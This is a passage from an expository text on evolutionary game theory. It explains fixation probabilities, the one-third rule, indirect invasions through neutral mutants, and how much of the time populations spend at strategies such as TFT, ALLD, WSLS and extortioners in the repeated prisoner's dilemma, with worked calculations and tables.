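Nowak and colleagues also found a simple condition for a mutant to be more likely to take over than a neutral one. It applies when each of the two strategies is the best reply to itself, as TFT and ALLD are when the game is long enough but not endless. The mutant then earns more than the resident only when its share of the population is above a threshold x*. If selection is weak and the population size N is large, the mutant's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value of 1/N when x* is below one third. Traulsen and Hauert specify that selection is weak in this sense if N times the selection strength is well below 1.

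The rule follows from the fixation formula. Under weak selection, each ratio γ(j) is approximately 1 minus β times the mutant's payoff advantage when it has j copies, and the product of the first i ratios is approximately 1 minus β times the sum of the first i advantages. The denominator is then approximately N minus β times a double sum of these advantages, so the mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the double sum is positive.

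The advantage with j copies enters N − j of the N − 1 products, so the early stages carry more weight. The weighted average number of copies is (N + 1)/3. Since the advantage changes linearly with j, its weighted average is its value at (N + 1)/3 copies. A mutant therefore does better than a neutral one if it is ahead when it makes up about a third of the population. Traulsen and Hauert explain this fraction intuitively by noting that, during an invasion, an invader meets its own type in one third of its interactions on average.

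For smaller populations, the condition is that the mutant must be ahead at exactly (N + 1)/3 copies. A mutant then meets (N − 2)/3 other mutants and (2N − 1)/3 residents, while a resident meets (N + 1)/3 mutants and (2N − 4)/3 other residents. Comparing their payoffs and multiplying by three gives the inequality that Nowak and colleagues state:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

Here only, a is a mutant's payoff against another mutant and b is its payoff against a resident, while c is a resident's payoff against a mutant and d is its payoff against another resident.

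Their example is TFT against ALLD in a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. TFT is a best reply to itself once the game lasts more than two rounds on average. For selection to favour its replacing ALLD, the game has to last longer:

| Players | Average number of rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| Very many | 3 |

With only two players, no number of rounds is enough, because the TFT player's only partner is a defector. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a large population requires 2.5 rounds.

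Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population, TFT is more likely to replace ALLD than the reverse if the threshold is below one half. With pairwise imitation, this holds at any selection strength. In the same donation game, the threshold is below one half when the game lasts more than two rounds. Between 2 and 2.5 rounds, under weak selection, each strategy is less likely to replace the other than a neutral mutant would be, but TFT is still more likely to replace ALLD than the reverse.

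### How far the rule reaches

The one-third rule holds for many models of imitation and reproduction. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) show in *Universality of weak selection* that it holds for every pairwise imitation process in which players sometimes copy others who are equally successful and the copying probability rises in proportion to small payoff differences. Models in which this probability rises at different rates give the same results once the selection strength is adjusted. The rule can fail if the copying probability depends on the cube of the payoff difference, because small differences then have almost no effect. It can also fail if the population is growing. In simulations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016), selection can raise a mutant's chance of success even when the threshold is one third or higher.

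The one-third rule requires weak selection, which is a more serious restriction here. The ten-round game has a threshold of 1/18, far below one third, yet at β = 10 TFT does worse than a neutral mutant. Even at β = 1, where the rule's prediction is correct, N × β is 100, so its conditions do not hold. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with a threshold of 2/9 in which payoffs translate directly into fitness. The mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N only in populations of 10 to 76. In larger populations it falls below 1/N, because the same selection strength has more effect. Nowak and colleagues note that at any fixed positive selection strength, a mutant's fixation probability against a strict Nash equilibrium resident goes to zero as the population grows.

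### Beating 1/N is not the same as being likely to win

A fixation probability above 1/N means only that a mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, which nearly always dies out. In the ten-round game at β = 1, TFT is almost five times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant, but 95 per cent of TFT mutants still die out. The advantage is much smaller where the one-third rule strictly applies. At β = 0.001, TFT's fixation probability is 0.01024, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant, so it takes about 98 TFT mutants on average for one to take over a population of defectors, instead of 100.

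Taylor and colleagues distinguish between invasion and replacement. Selection favours invasion if a single mutant earns more than the residents, and it favours replacement if the mutant's fixation probability is above 1/N. In the ten-round game at β = 1, selection opposes TFT's invasion of ALLD but favours TFT replacing ALLD. TFT is at a disadvantage while it is rare, but its advantage once it is more common more than compensates. Nowak and colleagues call a resident evolutionarily stable in a population of N players only if selection opposes both invasion and replacement. ALLD is therefore not evolutionarily stable against TFT in this game, although it is a strict Nash equilibrium when TFT is the only alternative.

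The practical effect of a low takeover probability depends on how many TFT mutants arise. If each appears alone among defectors, one takeover requires an average of about ten mutants in the endless game, 21 in the ten-round game at β = 1 and 186 at β = 10. A lone defector in a TFT population takes over with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ in the endless game, so other mutants have to weaken TFT's majority before ALLD can end it.

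## Invasion in two steps

TFT can displace defectors by itself when games are endless, but not when they are short. Suppose a game lasts four rounds on average (δ = 3/4), with b = 3 and c = 1. TFT then earns less than ALLD until it makes up a sixth of the population. Under pairwise imitation with β = 1, a lone TFT player takes over a population of 100 with probability 0.005, half that of a neutral mutant, and a population of 1,000 with probability 10⁻¹¹. Yet simulated populations of about 1,000 players escape from defection in games of this length.

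Populations escape from defection in two steps. A neutral mutant first spreads by chance, which then gives a second mutant an advantage it did not have before. *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting* (van Veelen, 2007) named this an *indirect invasion*. The resident strategy must have a neutral mutant, drift must make this mutant common, some other strategy must profit from its presence, and a player must adopt that other strategy while the neutral mutant is still common.

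### Out of defection through STFT

García and van Veelen's example starts from ALLD, with STFT as the neutral mutant. The strategy that profits, which they call CTFT, cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player's last move. The calculations below use their payoffs, R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, with δ = 3/4. Each payoff is 1 higher than in the standard case, so the payoff differences are the same.

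ALLD and STFT players all earn 1 per round from one another. CTFT does worse against ALLD. It earns nothing in the first two rounds and 1 in each later round, so it averages δ² = 0.56. Against STFT, CTFT earns nothing in the first round. STFT then copies its cooperation, and CTFT cooperates again in the second round, so the two cooperate from then on and CTFT averages 3δ = 2.25.

If STFT has a share y of the population and ALLD has the rest, a lone CTFT player in a large population earns 0.5625(1 − y) + 2.25y. This exceeds 1 when y is above 7/27, or about 26 per cent. Without any STFT players, CTFT would have to reach 39 per cent of the population before it earned more than ALLD.

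Only drift can bring STFT to 26 per cent. A neutral mutant reaches m copies with probability 1/m, so it reaches a share y of a population of N players with probability 1/(Ny). About one STFT mutant in 26 reaches 26 per cent among 100 players, and about one in 260 among 1,000 players.

Once CTFT begins to spread, STFT is no longer neutral. It earns 3.25 against CTFT, while ALLD earns only 2.31 because CTFT stops cooperating with it after two rounds. STFT therefore gains on ALLD, which increases CTFT's advantage. Under the replicator equation, ALLD disappears from any starting point with more than 26 per cent STFT and a little CTFT. CTFT and STFT then coexist, because STFT gains from defecting against CTFT in the first round but does badly against itself. If x is CTFT's share, CTFT earns 2.25 + 0.75x and STFT earns 1 + 2.25x. These are equal at x = 5/6, so without further mutants the population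 settles at about 83 per cent CTFT. Everyone then earns 2.875, close to the 3 that full cooperation would give.

Other strategies can take CTFT's place:

| Strategy that follows STFT | Earns against ALLD | Earns against STFT | Gains when STFT's share exceeds | Final share in a mixture with STFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFT | 0.56 | 2.25 | 26% | 83% |
| TFT | 0.75 | 1.71 | 26% | 100% |
| ALLC | 0 | 2.25 | 44% | 83% |

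TFT and STFT take turns defecting, so in every round one cooperates and the other defects. TFT earns less from STFT than CTFT does, but it also loses less to ALLD, and the two effects cancel exactly in this game. TFT displaces STFT completely, because it earns 0.71 more than STFT at every mixture of the two. ALLC is the least promising of the three, because ALLD gains more from it than STFT does.

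The remaining condition is that a CTFT mutant succeeds before an ALLD mutant does. In a population of 100, one STFT mutant in a hundred takes over, and STFT then stays until another mutant succeeds. At β = 1, a lone CTFT player among 99 STFT players avoids early extinction with probability 0.7. ALLD is neutral against STFT, so a lone ALLD player takes over with probability 0.01. CTFT could therefore arise seventy times less often than ALLD and still have an even chance of succeeding first. A CTFT mutant can also succeed before STFT has taken over, which happens more often at higher mutation rates.

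### Back to defection through ALLC

The same process can end cooperation. In a population of TFT players, ALLC is a neutral mutant because everyone cooperates in every round, so its share can drift. According to the lecture slides *Good and Evil*, a defector in the same game earns 4 − 3δ against TFT and 4 against ALLC, while the cooperators earn 3 from one another. With δ = 3/4, a lone defector earns 1.75 + 2.25z if ALLC's share is z. This exceeds the cooperators' 3 when z is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

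But ALLD takes over only if ALLC starts above 83 per cent; 56 per cent is not enough. TFT earns 0.75 against a defector and ALLC earns nothing, so as ALLD spreads, it reduces the share of ALLC, the source of its advantage. For example, if a few defectors appear in a population of two thirds ALLC and one third TFT, under the replicator equation ALLD rises to about 10 per cent and then dies out, leaving ALLC at 40 per cent.

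Drift therefore has further to go in this direction than in the escape from ALLD. Among 100 players, an ALLC mutant reaches 83 per cent with probability 1/83, while an STFT mutant reaches the 26 per cent needed for escape with probability 1/26. This comparison covers only one route in each direction, and mutation may produce ALLD far more often than CTFT.

Defectors can also invade the mixture of CTFT and STFT. ALLC earns the same as CTFT against both strategies in the mixture, and both earn the same against ALLC as against CTFT, so ALLC can replace CTFT by drift. Once ALLC makes up 46 per cent of the population, a lone defector earns more than the others.

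### Why no equilibrium is safe

Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument against evolutionary stability already relied on combinations of mutants. The usual illustration has TFT as the resident and a more tolerant mutant, tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. The two strategies behave identically while everyone cooperates. If mutation also supplies a few STFT players, tit-for-two-tats does better than TFT, because it overlooks STFT's opening defection and the pair then cooperate. This breaks the tie between TFT and tit-for-two-tats even if STFT does not spread.

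Every strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has neutral mutants, so none is evolutionarily stable. Strategies do differ in whether neutral drift can take the population to a strategy against which some mutant has an advantage. In *Robustness against indirect invasions*, van Veelen (2012) calls a strategy *robust against indirect invasions* if no mutant has an advantage against it and no chain of mutants, each neutral to the one before, leads to a strategy against which some mutant has an advantage. A population that starts at a robust strategy can still drift among the strategies reachable through such chains, but selection brings it back if it strays from them. This requirement is stricter than neutral stability, which considers one mutant at a time, and weaker than evolutionary stability, which allows no neutral mutants.

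García and van Veelen (2016) proved that no equilibrium meets this criterion if the continuation probability is high enough, not even a mixture of finitely many strategies.

For an equilibrium with some cooperation, the proof uses a neutral mutant that lacks the resident's punishment, as in Volij's construction. The mutant makes the moves that two residents make against each other, whatever the other player does. ALLD does better against this mutant than the mutant does against itself, because ALLD receives b whenever the mutant cooperates and never incurs c. ALLD can therefore invade once the mutant is common enough. ALLC is such a mutant when the resident is TFT.

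An escape towards more cooperation requires the opposite change, in which a mutant adds a reward. Suppose the residents defect in some round. A mutant can behave as they do, except that it cooperates later with anyone who cooperates in that round. Since no resident does so, the mutant never gives the reward and is neutral. Once the mutant is common, a player who cooperates in that round can profit from the reward. STFT is a mutant of this kind among defectors.

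The reward for cooperating first comes in later rounds, so it outweighs the initial loss only if the game is likely enough to continue. A neutral mutant of ALLD never cooperates first, so a strategy that starts cooperation with it loses c in one round. At best, the mutant then gives b in every later round. With each round weighted by its probability, the strategy that starts gains if δb > (1 − δ)c, which means that δ must exceed c/(b + c). With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 1/4, or an average of 1.33 rounds. In shorter games ALLD is robust, although it has neutral mutants. The strategy that profits at δ just above 1/4 cooperates once and then defects for the rest of the game. For a strategy that goes on to cooperate with STFT, δ must exceed c/b, which is 1/3, or an average of 1.5 rounds.

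The theorem assumes that players make no mistakes. If they make mistakes, STFT is only nearly neutral, and a chain that leads out of ALLD may have to begin with such a mutant.

### Are the paths too rare to matter?

A proof that a path exists does not show how often mutation produces the strategies along it. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), an early version of the 2016 paper, raises this objection in its abstract, noting that there are infinitely many strategies and that those leading out of an equilibrium might be a tiny fraction of them.

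A strategy that never randomises and depends only on the previous round consists of five choices, one for the opening move and one after each of the four possible outcomes, so there are 32 combinations. Of these, 24 cooperate with a defector at some point and so lose payoff. Another four never cooperate with anyone, so they behave exactly like ALLD. The remaining four, which include STFT, are also neutral among defectors, but they reward the other player's first cooperation by cooperating in the next round. An eighth of all the combinations could therefore serve as the first step.

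No such count is possible for an unlimited set of strategies, so the evidence for that case comes from simulation. García and van Veelen represent each player as a finite automaton, with no limit on the number of states. They had shown elsewhere that such automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes. Every player in the first generation is a one-state ALLD automaton. In each generation the program pairs the players at random, and each pair plays one game of random length. The program then chooses a parent for each member of the next generation, with probability proportional to the parent's payoff.

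After that, each new player has a small probability of mutating. A mutation can add a state, delete a state, change a state's move, or change which state comes next. Some sequence of these four operations turns any automaton into any other, but a single mutation always starts from a strategy already in the population. In the runs García and van Veelen show, δ is 3/4 and the mutation probability is 10⁻⁴, so a population of 1,024 produces about one mutant every ten generations. The average payoff rises and falls repeatedly as the population moves between defection and cooperation.

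To find out how these changes happen, they had to decide when a population has left an equilibrium, since new mutants constantly appear and most soon vanish. They describe the population by the fewest strategies that together make up at least 90 per cent of it, starting with the most common, so a mutant that dies out before reaching 10 per cent usually doesn't change the description. A separate algorithm finds the best reply to a given automaton, which shows whether that automaton is a Nash equilibrium. In large populations, nearly all the strategies that prevail are Nash equilibria.

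A departure counts as an indirect invasion if one or more neutral mutants enter and a mutant with an advantage follows. If several neutral mutants enter in a row, the whole sequence counts once. In all other departures, a mutant became common despite earning less. Indirect invasions account for more than 80 per cent of departures in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent at 1,000.

The fixation formula predicts the increase with population size, because as N grows, the chance of taking over falls much faster for a mutant with a fixed disadvantage than for a neutral one. A figure near 100 per cent therefore means that when a large population leaves an equilibrium, it almost always leaves this way, not that departures are frequent.

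The better answer to the objection is that the populations start from ALLD, leave it, and later return, even though the mutation process was not designed to produce any particular strategy. *In and out of equilibrium* likewise concludes that the paths are "not too rare to be found by a reasonable mutation process". How far this conclusion generalizes depends on which mutation processes count as reasonable. Small changes to an automaton produce many strategies that behave like the resident except in situations that do not currently arise, and these are the neutral mutants that a two-step invasion requires. A different way of generating strategies could supply fewer of them.

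The existence of paths in both directions also does not determine how much time the population spends cooperating. *In and out of equilibrium* predicted that the population would be "(reasonably) cooperative" on average. Two years later, *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), which also allowed every finite automaton as a mutant, reported that defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation. Cooperation reached high levels only when players were slightly more likely than chance to meet others with their own strategy.

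## How much of the time a population defects when mutations are rare

Populations can leave defection and also fall back into it, so the share of time they spend defecting matters. Calculating this share directly is laborious, because a population of 100 players with three strategies has 5,151 possible compositions. When mutations are rare, though, only the three compositions in which everybody plays the same strategy matter.

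### From thousands of compositions to three

When mutations are rare, a population can be treated as jumping from one uniform state to another. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation processes with small mutations* that this simplification is exact in the limit of rare mutation. Suppose that everyone plays ALLD. Nothing changes until a mutant appears. If the next mutation is far enough away, the new strategy either dies out or spreads by imitation to everyone, and the population is uniform again. The probability of a jump from X to Y is the probability that a Y mutant arises among X players, multiplied by the probability that its strategy then takes over, called its fixation probability.

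The proof places three conditions on the model. Imitation must never bring back a strategy that nobody plays. Without mutation, every mixed population must eventually become uniform. As the mutation rate falls towards zero, the probability that a uniform population acquires two mutants at once must fall faster than the mutation rate. Pairwise imitation and the Moran process both meet these conditions. The population then contains two strategies for a share of time proportional to the mutation rate, and three or more for a much smaller share. Two models that behave alike whenever only two strategies are present therefore give the same long-run shares, even if they behave quite differently when three are present. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof, which also covers some processes in which certain states cannot be reached from others.

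Write p(X→Y) for the probability that a single Y mutant takes over a population of X players, and suppose for now that all mutations are equally likely. With two strategies, A and B, the population must in the long run jump from A to B as often as from B to A, which gives

time at A / time at B = p(B→A) / p(A→B).

Under pairwise imitation, this ratio equals exp(β × S), where S is the sum of A's payoff advantages over B for each number of copies of A from 1 to N − 1. For TFT and ALLD in the endless game without mistakes, S is 98, so the ratio is about 4 × 10⁴². If these were the only two strategies, the population would practically never defect.

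With three strategies, each one has a weight, and its share of the time is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The weight of A is

p(B→A) × p(C→A) + p(B→A) × p(C→B) + p(C→A) × p(B→C).

Each product represents one way the other two states can lead to A. In the first, both lead there directly. In the second, C leads there through B, and in the third, B leads there through C. Exchanging the letters gives the weights of B and C.

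If some mutations are more likely than others, each p must be multiplied by the probability of the corresponding mutation, which can change the result a great deal. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each a strict Nash equilibrium. A population of ten spends 6 per cent of its time at the second strategy when all mutations are equally likely. If players of that strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, this rises to 87 per cent, because the population stays there a hundred times longer on each visit. In a population of 50, the same change raises the share only from almost nothing to 0.4 per cent, because the fixation probabilities then differ by much more than a factor of 100.

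### ALLD, TFT and ALLC in the standard case

In the endless game with b = 3, c = 1, 100 players and β = 1, the population moves from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. The table shows the probability of each jump and the resulting share of time spent at each strategy.

| | No mistakes | Vanishingly rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD → TFT | 0.102 | 0.074 |
| TFT → ALLC | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| ALLC → ALLD | 0.643 | 0.643 |
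| **Time at ALLD** | 9% | 81% |
| **Time at TFT** | 90% | 10% |
| **Time at ALLC** | 1% | 9% |

When players make no mistakes, TFT and ALLC are neutral to each other, so the population can also jump from ALLC back to TFT with probability 0.01. All other jumps are too unlikely to matter. The weights are then 0.01 × 0.643 = 0.0064 for ALLD, 0.102 × (0.643 + 0.01) = 0.066 for TFT, and 0.01 × 0.102 = 0.001 for ALLC.

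Counting mutants makes this result easier to see. Half of the mutants that appear among defectors play TFT, and about one in ten of those takes over, so the population leaves ALLD after about 20 mutants on average. It leaves ALLC after three. It leaves TFT only after about 200, because only a neutral ALLC mutant has any real chance of taking over there. The population moves through these states in a cycle, so it visits each equally often and spends most of its time at TFT.

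Mistakes make a TFT population much easier to replace. They halve what two TFT players earn from each other, but ALLC players still earn 2 against TFT and against one another because they never retaliate. A lone ALLC player among TFT players therefore earns almost 1 more than they do, instead of the same amount, and takes over with probability 0.63. Baek and colleagues describe the same weakness in their model with mistakes, where ALLC easily invades TFT and defectors soon undermine ALLC.

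The population now stays at TFT for only about three mutants, and at ALLD for 27. Escape from ALLD takes just over a third longer than before, but ALLD's share of the time is nine times as large, almost entirely because cooperation lasts so briefly after an escape. Cooperation falls from about 91 per cent of all rounds in the first case to 14 per cent in the second. This is an even larger drop than the fall in TFT's share suggests, because error-prone TFT players cooperate with one another only half the time.

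Both columns describe an endless game, in which every pair eventually makes mistakes, however rare they are. If games last ten rounds and one move in ten thousand is a mistake, most pairs of TFT players never make one, and TFT and ALLC are again almost neutral.

Using a strategy that tolerates mistakes, such as GTFT, does not by itself prevent defection. GTFT players recover quickly after an accident, but GTFT is also neutral to ALLC, and defectors resist it better than they resist TFT. When GTFT with q = 1/3 replaces TFT in the standard case, ALLD takes up 95 per cent of the time. Tkadlec and colleagues prove that for large populations with ALLD, GTFT and ALLC, ALLD's share approaches 100 per cent, whatever the values of q and the cost. The presence of ALLC does more to restore defection than additional defectors do. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation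 was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. In the standard case, too, GTFT takes up nearly all the time if ALLC is absent, because defectors can hardly ever displace GTFT directly.

### Finite games and the cost of playing tit-for-tat

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005), which uses the same three strategies. The game has a finite number of rounds, and TFT pays a small cost for its complexity. A lone TFT player therefore earns less than the defectors around it, and a lone ALLC player earns more than the TFT players around it. The population still keeps cycling through all three strategies, but it can spend almost all of its time playing TFT.

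This result depends on the number of rounds, the cost and the population size. The next table shows how much the first two matter in the standard case. It gives ALLD's share of the time when players make no mistakes and TFT has a cost of k per round.

| Cost k | Endless game | Ten rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 83% |

Shortening the game affects only the escape from defection. TFT's fixation probability among defectors falls from 0.102 to 0.047, so the share of time the population spends at ALLD roughly doubles, but TFT and ALLC still earn equal payoffs. A complexity cost makes TFT both less likely to replace ALLD and more likely to be replaced by ALLC. At k = 0.1 in the endless game, TFT takes over from ALLD about half as often as it does without the cost, and ALLC takes over from TFT almost ten times as often.

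TFT's share can come close to 100 per cent only if three conditions hold. The complexity cost k has to be so small that N × β × k is well below 1, because otherwise ALLC takes over from TFT more often than a neutral mutant would. The game has to be long enough for drift to carry TFT past its invasion threshold. The population also has to be large, because TFT then lasts for a number of mutants proportional to N, while ALLD lasts for a number proportional only to √N. With 1,000 players and no cost, ALLD's share falls to 3 per cent in the endless game. In the ten-round game it rises to 50 per cent, because a larger population also needs more TFT players to reach the threshold. The worked example without mistakes describes the most favourable version of the model, with no cost and no first-round loss. In the version with mistakes, ALLC has a definite advantage over TFT, as it does when the complexity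 cost is high.

The 2005 paper stated its result about population size and length of game without proof. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, supplied the tools to verify it. They consider all imitation processes in which at most one player switches at a time and the more successful of two strategies is more likely to gain a player than to lose one. Their first step is to find how fixation probabilities change as the population grows:

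| Relation between mutant and resident | Mutant's fixation probability in a large population |
|---|---|
| Mutant does better at every mixture | Settles at a positive value |
| The two are neutral | Falls as 1/N |
| Resident is a strict Nash equilibrium against the mutant | Falls exponentially with N |

They then compare the possible routes between uniform states, as in the three-strategy formula. Jumps with exponentially small probabilities soon become negligible beside the others, so knowing which jumps these are is often enough.

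They apply this to ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS, without mistakes or a complexity cost. If the number of rounds is finite and the population grows without limit, ALLD's share approaches 100 per cent. ALLD is a strict Nash equilibrium, so every jump away from it becomes exponentially unlikely. The cooperative strategies are neutral to one another, so drift takes the population from any of them to ALLC with a probability that falls only as 1/N, and ALLD then takes over quickly.

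The result reverses if the length of the game increases first. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that, for any desired accuracy, there is a minimum population size such that populations in any range of sizes above it almost always play TFT or WSLS, provided the game is long enough. The required number of rounds depends on the largest population in the range. This is their precise version of the claim that cooperation prevails in populations that are neither too small nor too large. The result also requires the mutation rate to go to zero before the population grows, since a large population with a fixed mutation rate need not be uniform most of the time.

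### When win-stay, lose-shift is available

TFT cannot recover from mistakes or keep out ALLC, so another strategy might sustain cooperation better once a population has left ALLD. In 2007, Imhof and colleagues examined WSLS as a candidate, using an endless game with rare mistakes and a Moran process. WSLS recovers quickly from mistakes, and against ALLC it benefits from its own. A WSLS player who defects by mistake against ALLC earns 3, which counts as a success, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. WSLS therefore defects about half the time against ALLC and averages 2.5, while ALLC averages 0.5, so ALLC cannot enter a WSLS population by drift.

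WSLS has trouble entering a population of defectors, because it cooperates with them in every second round. Suppose first that ALLD and WSLS are the only strategies, in a large population. If WSLS has a share x, its advantage over ALLD is

x(b − c) − (1 − x)c/2 − xb/2.

WSLS's payoff advantage over ALLD is −c/2 when WSLS is very rare and b/2 − c when nearly everyone plays it, and it changes linearly in between. If b is below 2c, ALLD is ahead at every mixture. If b is above 2c, each strategy is the best reply to itself. According to the two-strategy ratio, the long-run balance depends on the sum of WSLS's advantages over all mixtures, or equivalently their average, (b − 3c)/4. The population therefore spends most of its time playing WSLS if b is above 3c and ALLD if b is below 3c.

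Imhof and colleagues find the same threshold for weak selection in the Moran process. The threshold rises to about 3.6c when selection is strong. Under pairwise imitation, it is 3c at any selection strength, apart from a small correction because players do not play against themselves. With 100 players, the corrected threshold is 3.08c. In the standard case b is exactly 3c, just below this threshold, so ALLD takes up 88 per cent of the time and WSLS 12 per cent. Adding ALLC hardly changes these shares, because ALLD and WSLS both displace it easily.

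Adding TFT changes them completely. With all four strategies and vanishingly rare mistakes, the standard case gives these jump probabilities:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 0.074 |
| ALLD | WSLS | 0.00000006 |
| TFT | WSLS | 0.074 |
| TFT | ALLC | 0.63 |
| ALLC | WSLS | 0.41 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 0.643 |
| WSLS | ALLD | 0.0000005 |

The population would hardly ever leave ALLD if TFT were not available. With TFT, it leaves after a few dozen mutants and has a 45 per cent chance of reaching WSLS before it returns to ALLD. About three quarters of the routes that reach WSLS pass through ALLC, which WSLS exploits. The population then stays at WSLS for millions of mutants. Overall, it plays WSLS 99.998 per cent of the time, although WSLS's chances against ALLD alone are no better than they were without TFT.

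TFT itself takes up almost none of the time, so Imhof and colleagues call it a catalyst for cooperation. WSLS is weakest at displacing ALLD, and with TFT present it no longer has to be as good at this as ALLD is at displacing WSLS. It only has to resist a lone defector, which requires b to be above 2c. Imhof and colleagues prove that in large populations this is the exact threshold at any selection strength. When b is between 2c and 3c, the outcome depends on whether TFT is available. With b = 2.5 and 100 players, WSLS takes up 96 per cent of the time if TFT is available and less than a millionth if it is not.

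They also calculated shares for a population of 10,000 with c = 1 and a baseline fitness of 10. The last three columns come from a second calculation that also includes GTFT with q = 1/10.

| Benefit b | ALLD | WSLS | ALLD, with GTFT added | WSLS, with GTFT added | GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 1% | 36% | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 30% | 2% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 97% | 3% | 94% | 2% |
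| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

WSLS prevails at the higher benefits with or without GTFT. At the lower ones, the population can spend most of its time playing GTFT if GTFT is not too generous. With b = 1.5, raising q from 1/10 to 1/3 reduces GTFT's share of the time from 63 to 4 per cent, because 1/3 is the highest q at which it can resist defectors. Imhof and colleagues could not prove general results with GTFT included, so these figures are numerical only. Their conclusions about WSLS also apply only when both players move at the same time, because WSLS does not recover from mistakes in the same way if the players take turns.

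WSLS replaces TFT so thoroughly only because players make mistakes. Without mistakes, TFT, WSLS and ALLC all earn 2 from one another, and drift alone moves the population among them. In the standard case, the shares are then 60 per cent TFT, 30 per cent WSLS, 9 per cent ALLD and 1 per cent ALLC. Fudenberg and Imhof proved in 2008 that in large populations with b above 2c, TFT's share approaches two thirds and that of WSLS one third. If WSLS gives way to either TFT or ALLC, the population ends up at TFT, because ALLC soon gives way to ALLD and ALLD to TFT. If TFT gives way to ALLC, the population returns to TFT by the same route, so only a takeover by WSLS ends TFT's dominance. The population therefore moves from WSLS to TFT at twice the rate at which it moves from TFT to WSLS. If b is below 2c, defectors easily displace WSLS as well, and TFT's share approaches 100 per cent.

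## Extortioners as a temporary step out of defection

TFT helps WSLS replace ALLD by first displacing the defectors and then giving way to WSLS. Extortioners can do the same, which is more surprising because two extortioners earn no more from each other than two defectors do. Extortioners never gain an advantage over ALLD, so only drift can make them common.

### How one player can fix the ratio of two payoffs

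Extortioners are a kind of *zero-determinant strategy*, a class introduced by Press and Dyson (2012) in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. A zero-determinant strategy forces the two players' average payoffs in an endless game into a fixed linear relation, whatever the other player does. The name comes from a determinant that equals zero in Press and Dyson's proof. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a more elementary proof, which follows how a player's own cooperation changes from one round to the next.

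Suppose a player cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates, and never after the other player defects. If both have just cooperated, this player's probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 5/7, a change of −2/7. The table shows the change after each outcome for b = 3 and c = 1, with the player's own move listed first.

| Last round | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Own − 2 × other's | Change in own cooperation |
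|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2/7 |
| CD | −1 | 3 | −7 | −1 |
| DC | 3 | −1 | 5 | 5/7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is one seventh of the column before it. The changes over a game add up to at most 1 in either direction, because a probability stays between 0 and 1. Their average per round therefore tends to zero, and so does the average of "own − 2 × other's", which means that in the long run the player earns exactly twice what the other earns.

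The general condition is that the change equals α × own payoff + β × other's payoff + γ after every outcome, for fixed α, β and γ (β is not the selection strength here). In the donation game, this holds whenever the probabilities of cooperating after CC and DD add up to the same as those after CD and DC. ALLD, ALLC, TFT and GTFT all meet the condition, but WSLS does not, since its sums are 2 and 0. Some zero-determinant strategies, called *equalizers*, fix the other player's payoff. GTFT with q = 2/3 is an equalizer, so anyone who plays against it averages exactly 2.

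An extortioner fixes a ratio instead. The simplest kind looks only at the other player's last move, never cooperates after a defection, and cooperates with probability p after cooperation. If the other player cooperates in a share y of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share py. The extortioner then earns (b − cp)y and the other player earns (bp − c)y. Setting the first equal to χ times the second and solving for p gives

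p = (b + χc) / (c + χb).

When χ = 1, p is 1, as in TFT. With b = 3 and c = 1, p falls to 5/7 at χ = 2 and 0.34 at χ = 100, and it approaches c/b, or 1/3, as χ grows. If p were below 1/3, the other player would lose by cooperating.

Since the other player's payoff is proportional to y, the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate in every round, although this raises the extortioner's payoff χ times as much. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, Press and Dyson calculated that a player who always cooperates with an extortioner of factor 3 earns 1.91, while the extortioner earns 3.73. In every run of their simulations, a player who improved their score in small steps against a fixed extortioner ended up cooperating fully.

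Such a player, which their title calls an "evolutionary opponent", is one individual learning during a game. In a population, however, strategies spread by imitation, so a successful extortioner soon has to play other extortioners.

### What extortioners earn

These are the payoffs in the standard case with χ = 2. The TFT payoffs in the last column assume rare mistakes, which do not affect the other payoffs.

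| Partner | Extortioner earns | Partner earns | Partner earns against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WSLS | 0.84 | 0.42 | 2 |
| ALLC | 2.29 | 1.14 | 2 |

Extortioners earn zero against defectors and against one another, because no other payoffs fit the fixed ratio of gains. They also earn zero against TFT. A TFT player cooperates exactly as often as the extortioner, but the extortioner cooperates only 5/7 as often as the TFT player, so any initial or accidental cooperation soon dies out.

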